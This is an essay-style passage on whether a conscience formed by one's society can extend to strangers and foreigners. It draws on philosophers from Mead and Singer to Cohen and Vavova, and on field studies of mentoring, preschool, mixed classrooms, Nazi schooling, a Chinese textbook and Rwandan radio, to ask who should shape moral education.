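Niebuhr had a low opinion of how groups behave, but in the second chapter of *Moral Man and Immoral Society* he rejected the view that conscience is only social pressure. He pointed out that people sometimes defy their whole community, and some do so in the name of mankind. Mankind as a whole has no courts, newspapers or neighbours to put pressure on these dissenters, so something else must move them.

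On 16 March 1968, Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, saw American soldiers killing villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his two crewmen to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had other helicopters fly the villagers to safety. Many Americans treated him as a traitor for years afterwards.

Thompson's conduct is hard to explain as a response to pressure from the people around him, but his society may still have formed his conscience. The army's rules forbade soldiers to kill civilians, and he may have internalized that rule. A group can therefore teach its members a rule that protects outsiders, and a member can keep the rule when the group breaks it. Niebuhr's argument refutes the claim that conscience is a response to present pressure, but conscience could still be the result of past training.

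Dissenters also tend to have some support. Thompson's crewmen backed him, and Quakers who opposed slavery had the support of other Quakers. Niebuhr wrote, in a passage that the theologian Schubert Ogden quotes, that people are best able to defy a community when their conscience is "informed and reinforced by another community". Ogden wondered whether this means anything more than that conscience is individual, at least when the other community is in the background.

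If people could only apply the rules they grew up with, they would have no guidance in situations those rules didn't cover. If Thompson's army had had no rule against killing villagers, he would have had to see for himself that it was wrong.

### Mead's larger community

George Herbert Mead thought social training itself gives people the means to act for those outside their society. His *Mind Self and Society*, which an editor compiled from his lectures after his death, explains how children acquire a self by learning to see themselves as others do. A small child may play at being a policeman and then a thief, one role at a time. In a baseball game she has to keep in mind what every other player will do and expects of her. Eventually she learns to look at her own conduct as the community in general would, which Mead called taking the attitude of the "generalized other". Even when she criticizes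 herself, she uses a point of view she learned from other people.

Although this seems to leave her less able than ever to oppose her community, Mead believed that people can do so. He thought they could withstand the disapproval of a whole community only by "setting up a higher sort of community" that outvotes it. His example was the Hebrew prophets, who imagined a community in which all men were brothers. In Mead's view, a prophet speaks for more than himself because he thinks of himself as already belonging to a better society, and he judges the existing one by that society's standards.

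On this account, Thompson could have asked himself how the killings looked to the villagers, or how they would look to people a century later. He wouldn't have needed special training to consider the Vietnamese, because he could have used the same skill he once used with his playmates.

But a person can imagine how things look to someone else without caring about that person. A pitcher imagines what the batter expects in order to strike him out. Mead therefore needed a further principle, that people should take into account every interest their action involves. He compared this to a scientist's duty to consider all the facts that bear on a problem, and warned that we are tempted to overlook interests that conflict with our own. The principle clearly covers the people downstream, but it doesn't follow from Mead's account of how people come to have selves.

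Soon after George Herbert Mead died, the philosopher T. V. Smith, who had been his student and then his colleague, criticized his theory in *The Social Philosophy of George Herbert Mead*. Smith accepted that the community forms the self. "But what community?" he asked. He argued that someone from a small, united community will be at peace with herself but in conflict with outsiders, while someone from a large, divided society will feel its conflicts within herself. Smith concluded that Mead's hopes for social reform owed more to his generous character than to his theory.

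Mead was aware of the difficulty. Smith quotes his remark that a self "is restricted to the group whose roles it assumes" until it has entered a larger society and can maintain itself there. Mead also observed that people feel united with their compatriots mainly when they face a common enemy.

Internalizing a society's conflicts may be more useful than Smith allowed. Roman Madzia, in *Care of the S*, develops Mead's ideas by arguing that reflective thought has its roots in social conflict. Suppose a boy's father is on strike and his uncle is one of the policemen guarding the factory. If the boy has learned to see the strike as each of them does, he can't just repeat his family's opinion, because they disagree, so he has to form his own. A divided society might therefore produce more people who can see beyond a single group.

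Mead's account is a good answer to the claim that a socially formed conscience *cannot* extend beyond the group that formed it, but it gives us less reason to expect that it often will. Mead thought that in the rigid hierarchy of the Middle Ages, people who wanted to belong to a wider spiritual community had to withdraw from ordinary society, as monks did. Appealing to a higher community also doesn't always widen a person's concern. A fanatic who defies his peaceful neighbours in the name of his ancestors, or of a purified nation that doesn't exist yet, also believes that a better community outvotes the one he lives in, but the community he has in mind is smaller.

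### Do reasons stop at the border?

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that reasoning itself tends to widen people's concern.

1. People who live together and can reason will ask each other to justify what they do.
2. "Because it's good for me" won't satisfy anyone else, so they have to offer reasons that any member of the group could accept.
3. Once they are used to giving such reasons, they can see that their group is only one among many. "Because it's good for us" then looks as arbitrary as "because it's good for me".
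4. If they follow this thought through, they will give equal weight to everyone's interests, including those of any animal that can feel pleasure or pain.

Singer compared reasoning to an escalator, because people who step onto it may end up somewhere they never planned to go.

Step 3 is the doubtful one. Listeners won't accept "because it's good for me" as a reason, since they aren't the ones who benefit, but they will accept "because it's good for us", which includes them. The need to satisfy one's neighbours may explain why people began to give impartial reasons inside the group, but it gives them no motive to offer such reasons to anyone outside it.

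Singer's answer was that ideas have implications beyond the purpose for which people first used them. People presumably began counting to keep track of things, but counting led them to questions about prime numbers that didn't help with that purpose. Similarly, someone who has learned to ask whether a reason is impartial can ask this about the whole group's conduct, even if the group doesn't want to hear the answer.

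Consistency alone doesn't require a nationalist to give foreigners' interests the same weight as his compatriots'. He can say that *everyone*, foreigners included, should put their own country first, which makes no exception for himself. Mead noticed the same limit in Immanuel Kant's test of morality, which asks whether you could want everyone to act on the principle you are acting on. The test rules out stealing while expecting others to respect your property, but it doesn't help us choose between two principles that everyone could follow.

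Singer could reply that the nationalist's principle needs its own justification. Parents should usually put their own children first because children in general do better that way, and perhaps a similar argument applies to countries. But this reply works only if the good of everyone is the right test, which the nationalist denies.

Consistency does put some pressure on people who need something from outsiders. Suppose a third country, further upstream, plans to dam the river before it reaches the citizens who are planning their own dam. They will protest that nobody has the right to take water that other people depend on. Mead observed that when we assert a right, we call for a response that we think everyone should give, and that we are to some degree ready to give ourselves. The citizens would find it awkward to make this protest while building their own dam. But the people at the source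 of the river never have to protest, so they can favour "every country for itself" at no risk.

Many people accept step 3 when someone puts it to them. In *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle* (1997), Singer describes asking students whether they should rescue a child from a shallow pond if it only meant getting their clothes wet. He then asks whether it would matter if the child were far away, perhaps in another country, but just as easy to save. Nearly all agree that distance and nationality make no moral difference. His students had probably heard since primary school that all people are equal, so their answers are poor evidence of what reason achieves by itself. Agreeing also required nothing of them, whereas Singer concludes that they should give up new clothes and concert tickets to save lives abroad. Reasoning can convince people that they have no excuse for ignoring foreigners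 and still leave them with little desire to help.

### Mill's fear of analysis

Reasoning might even weaken the concern people already have for strangers. A woman who asks why she gives money to strangers may answer that her church trained her to do it, and then wonder why she should keep giving.

Mill took this possibility seriously in the third chapter of *Utilitarianism*. He believed that people acquire their moral feelings, and that a society can train conscience "in almost any direction", including absurd and harmful ones, with enough reward, punishment and early influence. But he thought that wholly artificial feelings gradually give way to "the dissolving force of analysis" as people become more educated. If concern for the general happiness were wholly artificial, people could analyse it away too.

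Something similar had happened to Mill himself. His father had brought him up to work for the improvement of mankind. At twenty, he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he wanted came about at once, and realized that he wouldn't. The introduction to *Mill on Ethics & Religion*, a volume of his collected works, explains that he blamed his education. His teachers had used praise and blame to attach his feelings to the right objects, and he came to see these attachments as artificial. They had also taught him to analyse everything, which made the attachments hard to keep.

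Mill argued in *Utilitarianism* that concern for others has a natural basis in "the desire to be in unity with our fellow creatures". He thought morality could be learned and still be natural, as speaking and building cities are. People can live together as equals only if they consider each other's interests, he argued, and by working together they come to feel that others' interests are their own. He expected this feeling to grow as societies abolished legal privileges, because there would be fewer people whose happiness others could ignore. He said that people who have the feeling regard it as something they would be worse off without, rather than as a superstition their education gave them.

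Mill admitted that in most people the desire for unity with others is much weaker than their selfish feelings, and that many don't have it at all. A bigger problem is that people may desire unity with some people and not others. Members of a regiment feel this desire strongly, and a soldier who examines his loyalty may also conclude that he would be worse off without it. Mill's explanation of how the feeling grows doesn't clearly extend to foreigners, because it depends on having to live with others as equals, and he made an exception for masters and slaves. If the people downstream have no army and nothing to trade, the citizens upstream don't have to live with them as equals.

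Analysis should weaken some feelings more than others. Suppose a village teaches its children to hate the next village for poisoning a well a century ago. A historian who shows that nobody poisoned it removes the reason for the hatred. Concern for strangers rests mainly on the belief that they can suffer, and research won't refute that. But group loyalty doesn't have to rest on a mistake either. A man can love his country without thinking it better than others, just as he can love his children without thinking them cleverer than the children next door. Analysis may end his contempt for foreigners without weakening his preference for his compatriots.

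### Whose concern is it?

A person's concern for others may survive analysis and still seem to belong to whoever instilled it. Suppose Ruth, like the nurse, gives money to strangers because her church taught her to care about them. Suppose Clara cared nothing for strangers until last night, when scientists secretly altered her brain while she slept. This morning they care equally about strangers, for the same reasons, and both are glad that they do.

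On the view of the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, the concern is as much Clara's own as Ruth's. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he observed that people have desires about their own desires. An addict may want a drug and also wish that he didn't want it, and the craving is then in a sense not his own. A desire is fully a person's own when she identifies with it. Frankfurt thought it didn't matter how she came to identify with it, so only Ruth's and Clara's present attitudes count.

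In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele imagined a university dean who has brainwashers turn Beth, an easygoing philosopher, into a psychological copy of her hardworking colleague Ann. Mele thought Beth's new values were not her own in the way Ann's were, because the brainwashers had bypassed Beth's ability to assess and change her values and left her practically unable to get rid of the new ones.

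In *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), John Christman proposed a different historical test, which asks whether a person would have resisted the process that gave her a desire if she had paid attention to that process. Clara would certainly have objected to the operation, but Ruth, thinking back to Sunday school, may find nothing to object to. Christman added that her acceptance counts only if the process didn't damage her ability to reflect on it.

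Clara is a problem for Frankfurt's view because anyone who can instil a desire can also instil approval of it. The historical views struggle to explain Ruth, since her parents never asked for her consent and a four-year-old can't assess her own values. Mele's supporters can reply that her parents didn't bypass an ability she didn't yet have, and that she could reconsider her upbringing later. This reply makes Ruth and Clara less different than they first appear. If Ruth's church had punished every question, so that she couldn't now imagine giving less, she would be rather like Clara. And if Clara spends the next twenty years arguing with sceptics and checking what her money achieves, and could stop giving if she wanted to, it would be odd to say that the concern still belongs to the scientists.

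The strangers get the same help from either woman, but whether she can question her concern for them will matter to others if circumstances change. When the nurse's mosquito nets turned out to be emptying a river of fish, somebody needed to notice and reconsider. A person who can't question her concern may go on sending nets. Soldiers whose training has left them unable to question their orders are dangerous for the same reason.

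### Should Ruth trust her upbringing?

Ruth may be satisfied that the concern is hers and still doubt that it is justified. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had a similar doubt about his politics. He grew up in a communist family in Montreal and still believed firmly in equality as an adult. In a lecture called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, he asked how he could go on believing something when he knew he believed it because of his upbringing.

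Cohen imagined identical twins who are separated at birth and meet twenty years later. One is a devout Presbyterian and the other a devout Catholic. Each has already heard the other's arguments and knows how to answer them. Then they realize that if they had swapped places as babies, each would almost certainly have the other's religion. Cohen thought this should disturb them, and the rest of us too, because it makes no difference whether we really have such a twin.

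He turned the worry into an argument.

1. It isn't rational to believe one thing rather than a rival if you know that you have no good reason to.
2. You have no good reason to unless you can justifiably think that your grounds are better than those of people who believe the rival.
3. Many people can see that they hold the beliefs of their upbringing because of that upbringing, and not because their grounds are better than other people's.
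4. Those beliefs are therefore irrational.

The argument doesn't threaten everything we learn as children. Someone whose parents taught him that the earth is round can produce far better evidence than a twin whose parents taught him that it is flat. But the argument does reach beyond religion and politics. Cohen had studied at Oxford, where most philosophers accepted a distinction, mostly rejected at Harvard, between truths that depend only on the meanings of words and truths that depend on the world. He accepted it too, but suspected that if he had gone to Harvard he would have rejected it, for reasons that would have seemed just as deep. He could find no clear mistake in his argument, but he had trouble believing that so many thoughtful people were irrational.

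*Irrelevant Influences* (Vavova, 2016) offers a way to tell harmful influences from harmless ones. You might take part in an experiment, read some data about pets and chronically ill patients, and become convinced that your grandmother needs a puppy. The researchers then tell you that they used hidden images to make half of the participants misread the data, and that they can't say which half you were in. You can't reasonably reply, "Pet therapy works, and I believe that it works, so I was in the half that wasn't misled." There is now an even chance that your judgement was faulty, and your reply relies on that same judgement.

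Vavova's principle is that you should become less confident in a belief to the extent that you have good independent reason to think you are mistaken about it. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief in question or on the arguments that led you to it. She rejected the stricter rule that you must have independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken. Nobody could satisfy that rule for all their beliefs at once, since they would have nothing left to check them with. So Ruth needs some sign that her church was an unreliable teacher, not just the knowledge that her belief came from it, since every belief comes from somewhere. She might find, for example, that its leaders made up the stories that first moved her or kept most of the money.

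Ruth could also meet a twin whose equally thoughtful family taught her that she needn't give to strangers. Vavova thought that Cohen probably should have become less confident, because he considered Harvard as good a school as Oxford and one of them had to be wrong. Ruth seems to be in the same position if she has no independent reason to think that her family was better at moral questions than her twin's. Both twins should then be less sure of their views about giving to strangers. This assumes that the question has a correct answer, which people who think that morality is not a matter of fact may deny.

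Even if Ruth becomes less sure of what she ought to do, she may still care. Cohen found it easier to accept that the past shapes our feelings than that it shapes our beliefs. Ruth's wish that children in other countries not die of malaria isn't a claim about the world, so it can't be false, although she may have false beliefs about how to prevent their deaths.

Ruth's self-interest has causes outside herself, just as her concern for strangers came from her church. Natural selection favoured creatures that looked after themselves because they left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not their interests mattered more than anyone else's. Her society has also taught her much of what she wants for herself, such as a bigger kitchen or a job with a title. Singer argued similarly that when we find a biological explanation for a moral conviction, such as the conviction that we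 should put our relatives first, we have less reason to treat it as self-evident. If having an outside cause is enough to discredit Ruth's generosity, it discredits her self-interest and her patriotism as well, so she can't justify keeping her money by saying that her concern for herself is natural and her concern for strangers is not.

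## Can schooling aim at everyone's good, and who would decide?

Ruth learned to care about strangers because she happened to be born into a particular church. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, several reformers proposed to leave less to chance by using laws and schools to bring up whole populations to serve the general good.

### Helvétius, Owen and Mill

The French philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius thought that people differ in character almost entirely because of their upbringing, which for him included laws, companions and accidents as well as teachers. He thought that people always pursue their own pleasure. In *On the Mind* (1758) he therefore advised lawmakers to use self-interest rather than preach against it, by rewarding actions that benefit the public and punishing those that harm it.

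A merchant who stopped cheating because of such a law would, like the driver who obeys the speed limit to avoid a ticket, behave better without having any new ultimate desire. The law would also benefit only the public its makers had in mind, as Helvétius realized. He thought that patriotism rules out love of mankind, and that this could change only if nations bound themselves together by common laws, as families do within a state.

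Robert Owen, a Welsh manufacturer, ran the cotton mills at New Lanark in Scotland from 1800 and tried out his ideas on the village there. In *A New View of Society* (1813–16), he claimed that people with influence could give any community any general character they chose. His school took the workers' children from about the time they could walk. The teachers told them never to hurt their playmates and to do all they could to make them happy, and Owen allowed no prizes or punishments. He trusted the adults less, and had a small block of wood hung beside each mill worker, coloured to show everyone how that person had behaved the day before.

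Visitors admired New Lanark, but Owen controlled its jobs, houses and shop, so it is hard to tell how much his teaching contributed. In 1825 he founded another community at New Harmony, Indiana, where members could argue about how to run it, and it broke up within about two years.

Mill combined both approaches in the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*. Like Helvétius, he wanted laws to bring each person's interest as close as possible to the interest of the whole. He also wanted education and public opinion to create an "indissoluble association" in everyone's mind between their own happiness and the good of the whole. He hoped that people would become unable to imagine being happy while harming the general good, and that they would often act from a direct impulse to promote it. This impulse goes beyond Helvétius's plan, because people who have it want others to do well even if they get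 no reward.

### A mentor once a week

Economists have since tested parts of Owen and Mill's idea in a controlled experiment. *The Formation of Prosociality* (Kosse, Deckers and colleagues, 2018) reports on 590 families in Bonn and Cologne with children of about seven to nine. In each family, income was low, neither parent had qualified for university, or a parent was raising the child alone. The researchers chose 212 families at random and offered their children a mentor. The mentors, mostly university students, volunteered to spend one afternoon a week with a child for up to a year. They cooked, went to the zoo or just talked, so the children learned from example and company rather than from lessons in kindness.

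Afterwards, the children divided tokens, which they could exchange for toys, between themselves and children they would never meet. One lived in their own city, one in a nearby city, and one in Africa, where a children's charity in Togo passed on the toys. The children also answered questions about how much they trusted people, and their mothers rated how considerate the children were in daily life.

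On a combined measure, children who had been offered a mentor scored 27 per cent of a standard deviation higher than the others, although a quarter of those offered a mentor never got one. If we picked one child at random from each group, the child who had been offered a mentor would have the higher score about 58 times in 100. Two years after the programme ended, the difference had shrunk only slightly, to 22 per cent. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that reviews such programmes, classes the effect as small. It reports that when researchers followed up 479 of the children in grades nine and ten, they studied the children's schooling, so the follow-up doesn't show whether the generosity lasted.

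The mothers' ratings hardly differed between the two groups. Kosse and colleagues think parents' ratings are less accurate than choices with real consequences, but the children may instead have become more generous in games and not at home. The combined measure is also an imperfect guide to how far the children's concern extended. Part of it is trust, which is a belief about other people rather than a wish to help them, and the rest doesn't distinguish gifts to the child in Africa from gifts to the child across town.

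### Preschool and ideas of fairness

A trial with younger children in Chicago Heights, Illinois, found no effect on selfishness. Cappelen, List and colleagues (2019), in *The Effect of Early Childhood Education on Social Preferences*, followed children whose families had been in a lottery when the children were three or four. Some children got a full-day preschool place, others had parents who were paid to attend classes on teaching them at home, and a control group got neither. More than two years after the programmes ended, 302 of the children shared out coins and stickers.

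When they divided coins between themselves and another child, all three groups kept about the same amount. The groups differed when they divided stickers between two *other* children:

| | Control group | Preschool | Parents' classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred giving one child 6 and the other 1 to giving each 2 | 42% | 49% | 57% |
| Average gap they left when one child had won all 10 stickers by luck | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
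| Average gap they left when one child had earned 8 and the other 2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Children who had been to preschool divided things more equally, and children whose parents had taken the classes were more willing to accept an unequal split if it increased the total. Both effects are only just statistically significant. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that preschool teachers tend to settle quarrels by making children share and take turns, while parents in the programme may have got used to favouring the child who would benefit most.

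These children's ideas about fairness changed without any change in how much they would give up. The new ideas could still matter for the common good, because a judge or a minister mostly divides things between other people. In that role, a better idea of fairness may do more good than a greater willingness to make sacrifices.

### Rich and poor in the same classroom

Many of Delhi's most expensive private schools lease their land cheaply from the state. In 2007, after pressure from a court, the city's government began to enforce an old condition of the leases. It ordered these schools to give a fifth of their places, free of charge, to children from households earning less than about $2,000 a year. The order covered only new pupils, so the older classes still had only rich pupils.

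Rao (2018), in *Familiarity Does Not Breed Contempt*, used this to study how poor classmates affect rich children. He collected data on more than 2,300 pupils in 17 schools and compared mixed year groups with older ones, and with the same year groups in schools that were exempt or had complied a year late. Having poor classmates raised the share of rich pupils who gave up weekend afternoons for a charity by 13 percentage points, from a base of 24 per cent. These pupils also gave 44 per cent more when sharing money with an anonymous poor child at another school. They gave 24 per cent more to rich strangers too, so pity for the poor can't be the whole explanation.

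Rao also had pupils choose a relay teammate from two runners, a faster one who was poor and a slower one who was rich. Almost a third chose the rich child when the prize for winning was about $1, but only 6 per cent did when it was about $10. Pupils with poor classmates were 12 percentage points less likely to choose the rich child. Mixing the classes had some drawbacks, since the rich pupils did slightly worse in English and their teachers reported more swearing.

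According to Rao, only four of the schools were exempt and two were late, so something unusual about one or two of them could have affected the comparison. But some schools assigned study partners by the alphabetical order of first names, so chance determined whether a rich child worked with a poor one. Rich children with poor study partners were more generous to the poor and more willing to play with them.

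Research on contact between groups has been less encouraging overall. Clochard, in *Reducing Prejudice*, combined 61 papers and found that contact reduced prejudice by about 0.3 standard deviations, but saw signs that journals had favoured positive results. Lowe (2025), in *Has Intergroup Contact Delivered?*, included only experiments with plans registered in advance, 41 in all. Their average effect was about a third as large, and contact improved people's attitudes to those they had met more than to the other group as a whole.

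This seriously limits efforts to teach concern for everyone, since people can meet only a tiny fraction of those their actions affect. Rao's pupils did become more generous to strangers, perhaps because they had shared a classroom with poor children for years.

### Schooling for hatred

Governments have also used schools to narrow whom people care about. Under the Nazis, German schools taught racial hatred in every subject. Young people also had to join the Hitler Youth, and 45 of the 105 pages in its official handbook were about racial ideology.

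In *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, Voigtländer and Voth (2015) looked for lasting effects of that indoctrination in surveys from 1996 and 2006. They counted people as committed anti-Semites if they gave extreme answers to three questions, such as whether Jews were partly responsible for their own persecution. About 10 per cent of those born in the 1930s met this definition, compared with 4 per cent of everyone surveyed. Those born in the 1930s were at most fifteen when the war ended and between 57 and 76 when surveyed.

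People of that age had also lived through bombing and defeat as children, so Nazi teaching may not explain the whole difference. But the increase was greatest in districts that had voted for anti-Semitic parties before 1914. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that indoctrination works best where it confirms an existing prejudice. Even in the worst-affected age group, about nine in ten people did not meet their definition of a committed anti-Semite.

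### A new textbook in China

China's government introduced a new high school politics textbook between 2004 and 2010, with the stated aim of giving students a correct view of the world. Provinces adopted it in different years, so students who started school a year apart might have studied different books. In *Curriculum and ideology*, Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017) surveyed nearly 2,000 students at Peking University, some of whom had used the old book and some the new one.

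Students who had used the new book trusted government officials more, considered China more democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. Their views shifted by 10 to 20 per cent of a standard deviation. On a typical question, the book persuaded about 8 per cent of the students who would otherwise have disagreed with the official view. The students knew that the Communist Party had political reasons for what it taught, and they could read other views online.

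The government also wanted students to care more about the environment and to have a sense of nationhood that included ethnic minorities. The book had no significant effect on either, and students who had used it reported no more cooperation with minorities than other students. Cantoni and colleagues point out that the book gave little space to the environment, and that students may have thought protecting it would slow economic growth. We therefore shouldn't conclude that wide concern is harder to teach than trust in officials.

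### Peace by propaganda

Autocratic governments, and not only free societies, can teach people to care about one another, which complicates the hopeful side's case. Rwanda is an example. In 1994 Hutu extremists killed more than 70 per cent of the Tutsi minority, and a radio station helped to incite the killing. Paul Kagame's government, which holds near-autocratic power, has since used radio, textbooks and compulsory community work to persuade people that they are Rwandans rather than Hutus or Tutsis.

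Blouin and Mukand (2019), in *Erasing Ethnicity?*, studied the government radio broadcasts, which hills block in some villages and not in others. They tested 438 people in 52 villages. In one game, players decided how much money to entrust to a partner, who could return some of it. When nobody else could see their decision, players in villages with reception entrusted 47 per cent more to partners of the other ethnic group than players in villages without it. Trust in partners of the same group did not differ. People in villages with reception were also about 16 percentage points more likely to choose someone from the other group as a partner for a shared task.

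Rwandans can go to prison for "genocide ideology", which the law defines very broadly, so critics suspect that many only pretend to have made peace. Blouin and Mukand found evidence of pretence in villages the station didn't reach, where people entrusted over 25 per cent more in public than in private. In villages that received it, people entrusted similar amounts either way, which suggests that the broadcasts had changed what they felt and not just what they showed.

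So an autocratic government seems to have used propaganda to make people less hostile to each other. Its aim was still narrower than the common good, because a Rwandan identity includes both Hutus and Tutsis but no one outside Rwanda. The government also benefits from the message, since the movement that brought it to power was mainly Tutsi and most Rwandans are Hutu.

Teachers' beliefs may matter as well as what governments tell them to teach. Lindskog and Carelli (2024) studied compulsory schooling reforms in 15 European countries, considering both the curriculum and teachers' convictions. They concluded that education's effect on support for autocratic leaders depends on the regime's ideology and on personal influence.

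### Who educates the educators?

In the third of his 1845 notes on the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, Karl Marx objected to reformers who think that circumstances and upbringing make people what they are. If they are right, circumstances and upbringing made the reformers too, and "the educator must himself be educated". Marx complained that such reformers divide society into two parts and place one above the other. When his collaborator Friedrich Engels published the notes in 1888, he added Robert Owen as an example.

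Owen could hardly deny that circumstances had formed him too. He also employed the workers, and sober, cooperative workers were good for his mill as well as for each other.

Marx's own solution was that people change themselves as they change their circumstances, so they don't need a separate class of educators. Workers might learn solidarity by striking together, for example. This resembles Dewey's view that people learn how a society works by trying to change it. But strikers may learn to care only about other strikers. The governments that later ruled in Marx's name also kept the division he had criticized, because they expected the population to learn from the party.

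B. F. Skinner, one of the behaviourists on whom Slote relied, thought it was a mistake to ask *whether* we should control people. His argument in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971) was roughly this:

1. People's surroundings control what they do, mainly through the consequences of their actions.
2. Teachers and governments that refuse to exercise control don't set anyone free. They leave people to other influences, such as advertisers, employers and chance.
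3. Scientists can find out which surroundings produce which behaviour.
4. We should therefore design our culture deliberately, and rely on rewards more than on punishments.

To stop the designers from abusing their power, Skinner wanted them to live under the arrangements they made for others. He also wanted the people they controlled to have some control over them.

The linguist Noam Chomsky attacked step 3 in *The Case Against B. F. Skinner* (1971). He argued that Skinner had no science of human behaviour to apply, and that outside the laboratory terms like "reinforcement" merely renamed familiar facts. If a woman keeps reading because she likes the book, we learn nothing by saying the book reinforces her reading. Chomsky also argued that Skinner's theory gave no reason to prefer a free society to a tyranny, and suggested that a well-run concentration camp might satisfy its principles.

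The field studies support Chomsky on step 3. The mentors in Germany and the new textbook in China had only modest effects, so educators seem able to influence people but not to design them. Skinner judged a culture by whether its practices help it survive. This standard is no better than Gintis's standard for a good norm, because a group can survive by stealing its neighbours' water.

Step 2 is harder to dismiss. Keeping rich children apart from poor ones in Delhi's elite schools seems to have been enough to make the rich children avoid the poor ones, without teaching them to look down on the poor. A government that left the schools alone would have let this continue.

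### Lewis's Conditioners

C. S. Lewis feared that educators would gain the kind of power Skinner wanted for them. In *The Abolition of Man* (1943), he wrote that teachers used to pass on values they also had to obey, much as grown birds teach young ones to fly. The teachers of the future, whom he called the Conditioners, would decide which values to produce in other people, as a poultry-keeper decides what to do with his chicks.

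Lewis thought the Conditioners could not let conscience guide them, because they would be deciding what kind of conscience people should have. Once they had explained away every belief that something is good, they could act only on what they happened to want. Chance, heredity and even digestion would determine those wants. The conquest of human nature would therefore leave everyone subject to the whims of a few.

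This argument assumes that people give up their values when they learn where the values came from. Ruth traced her concern for strangers to her church and still didn't want children to die of malaria. A Conditioner with a decent upbringing could likewise keep wanting people to be happy. Lewis is right only about Conditioners who have rejected every value they grew up with.

His contrast between the two kinds of teacher is still useful, because we can ask whether teachers live by their own lessons and what they gain if pupils believe them. A preschool teacher who tells children to take turns probably takes turns herself, and gains little more than a quiet classroom. Chinese officials gained much more from a textbook that made students trust them. But we wouldn't identify every bad teacher this way. A sincere fanatic who taught children to hate Jews might have lived by his lesson and gained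 nothing from it.

### Dewey's test of a society

In *Democracy and Education* (1916), Dewey proposed judging any group by how many different interests its members consciously share and how freely it deals with other groups. A gang of thieves does badly by this standard because its members share little besides the loot and have to keep away from everyone else. Dewey also doubted that a national government could run schools without using them for its own purposes. He thought this had happened in nineteenth-century Germany, where schools had stopped aiming to educate human beings and aimed instead to produce citizens who would serve the state.

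By this standard, Delhi's schools improved when they admitted poor pupils, and Nazi Germany was a disaster. Rwanda's record is mixed, because Hutus and Tutsis seem more willing to work together than before but can't talk freely about what divides them.

Dewey's test works less well for people who can't take part in the dealings between groups that he wanted to encourage. Groups that trade, argue and intermarry with each other have reasons to consider each other's interests, but people who aren't born yet can't do any of these things.

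### More than one teacher

Mill wanted education to have great power over people's feelings, but he didn't want one authority to hold that power. In *On Liberty* (1859) he argued that the state should make sure every child gets an education and help poor parents pay for it, but should not provide most education itself. He thought a general state education would mould people to be alike, in whatever way suited the dominant power.

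The field studies give some support to his view that children need more than one source of values. Nazi teaching had the greatest effect where it matched local tradition, so a family or church that disagreed may have offered some protection. The German mentors made the biggest difference to children whose mothers scored lowest on generosity and trust, which suggests that another adult can partly make up for what a parent lacks.

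A country can have many kinds of school even if each child hears only one point of view. In *Separation of Church and State Curricula?*, Adukia and Harrison (2025) compared American public school textbooks with those of religious schools. More than a third of the pages in each collection conveyed values about character, and the share was higher in the religious books. In a 2026 version of the study, they note that parents look for schools that reflect the values they want to pass on. A child may therefore hear much the same message at home, at school and in church.

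Different sources can also leave out the same things. Adukia and Harrison found few meaningful differences between the books that public schools use in Texas and California, two states with very different politics. A Texan and a Californian who disagree about most political issues might still have learned equally little about how their country's decisions affect farmers in Mexico.

### Letting pupils disagree

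Another safeguard is to teach pupils to question what they learn, including the idea that they should care about everyone. Mill suggested that examinations on disputed subjects should test only whether pupils know which opinions people hold and on what grounds, which would let pupils get full marks without agreeing with the examiner.

Schools that want such questioning have to reward it. China's reformers hoped the new curriculum would bring more discussion and less memorizing. But students taught under it described their teachers' methods much as other students did. Everyone was still preparing for the same kind of university entrance examination.

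If pupils are allowed to argue that they owe foreigners nothing, some will convince themselves. But pupils who have never heard the argument will have no answer when a politician makes it later. Pupils who are free to question the lesson are also more likely to notice if their help does harm, as the nurse's mosquito nets did.

This safeguard comes too late for the youngest children, who have to learn to share before they can debate whether they should. It may also be dangerous straight after a genocide. A government has good reason to keep people who call for murder off the radio. But Rwanda's restrictions go much further, and even prevent researchers from asking people whether they are Hutu or Tutsi. Blouin and Mukand had to guess people's ethnicity from whether they were entitled to money from a survivors' fund. This restriction also makes it hard for the government to learn whether its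 policy is working.

### Who should choose the lesson?

Parents have a strong claim to decide what their children learn, but parents in one group may want their children kept away from another group's children. Delhi's policy went ahead because a court pressed the government to act, and opponents challenged it up to India's Supreme Court. A central authority also imposed the textbook in China. We therefore can't tell whether a lesson will widen people's concern just by asking whether parents or the state chose it.

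When a lesson teaches pupils to care about certain people, or to ignore them, those people rarely have any say in it. For example, citizens of a country that wants to dam a river could vote freely on what their schools teach about water rights, but the people downstream in the next country would have no vote. Even pupils who learned to question everything might miss objections that would be obvious to a child across the border.

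Outsiders can sometimes help write the lesson. In 2006 French and German publishers brought out the first volume of a history textbook that historians from both countries had written together for their schools. A later volume covers the two world wars, so pupils in each country can read an account of them that the other country's historians helped write. This does not protect pupils against a prejudice that the French and the Germans share. Algerians, whom France ruled until 1962, had no part in planning the book.
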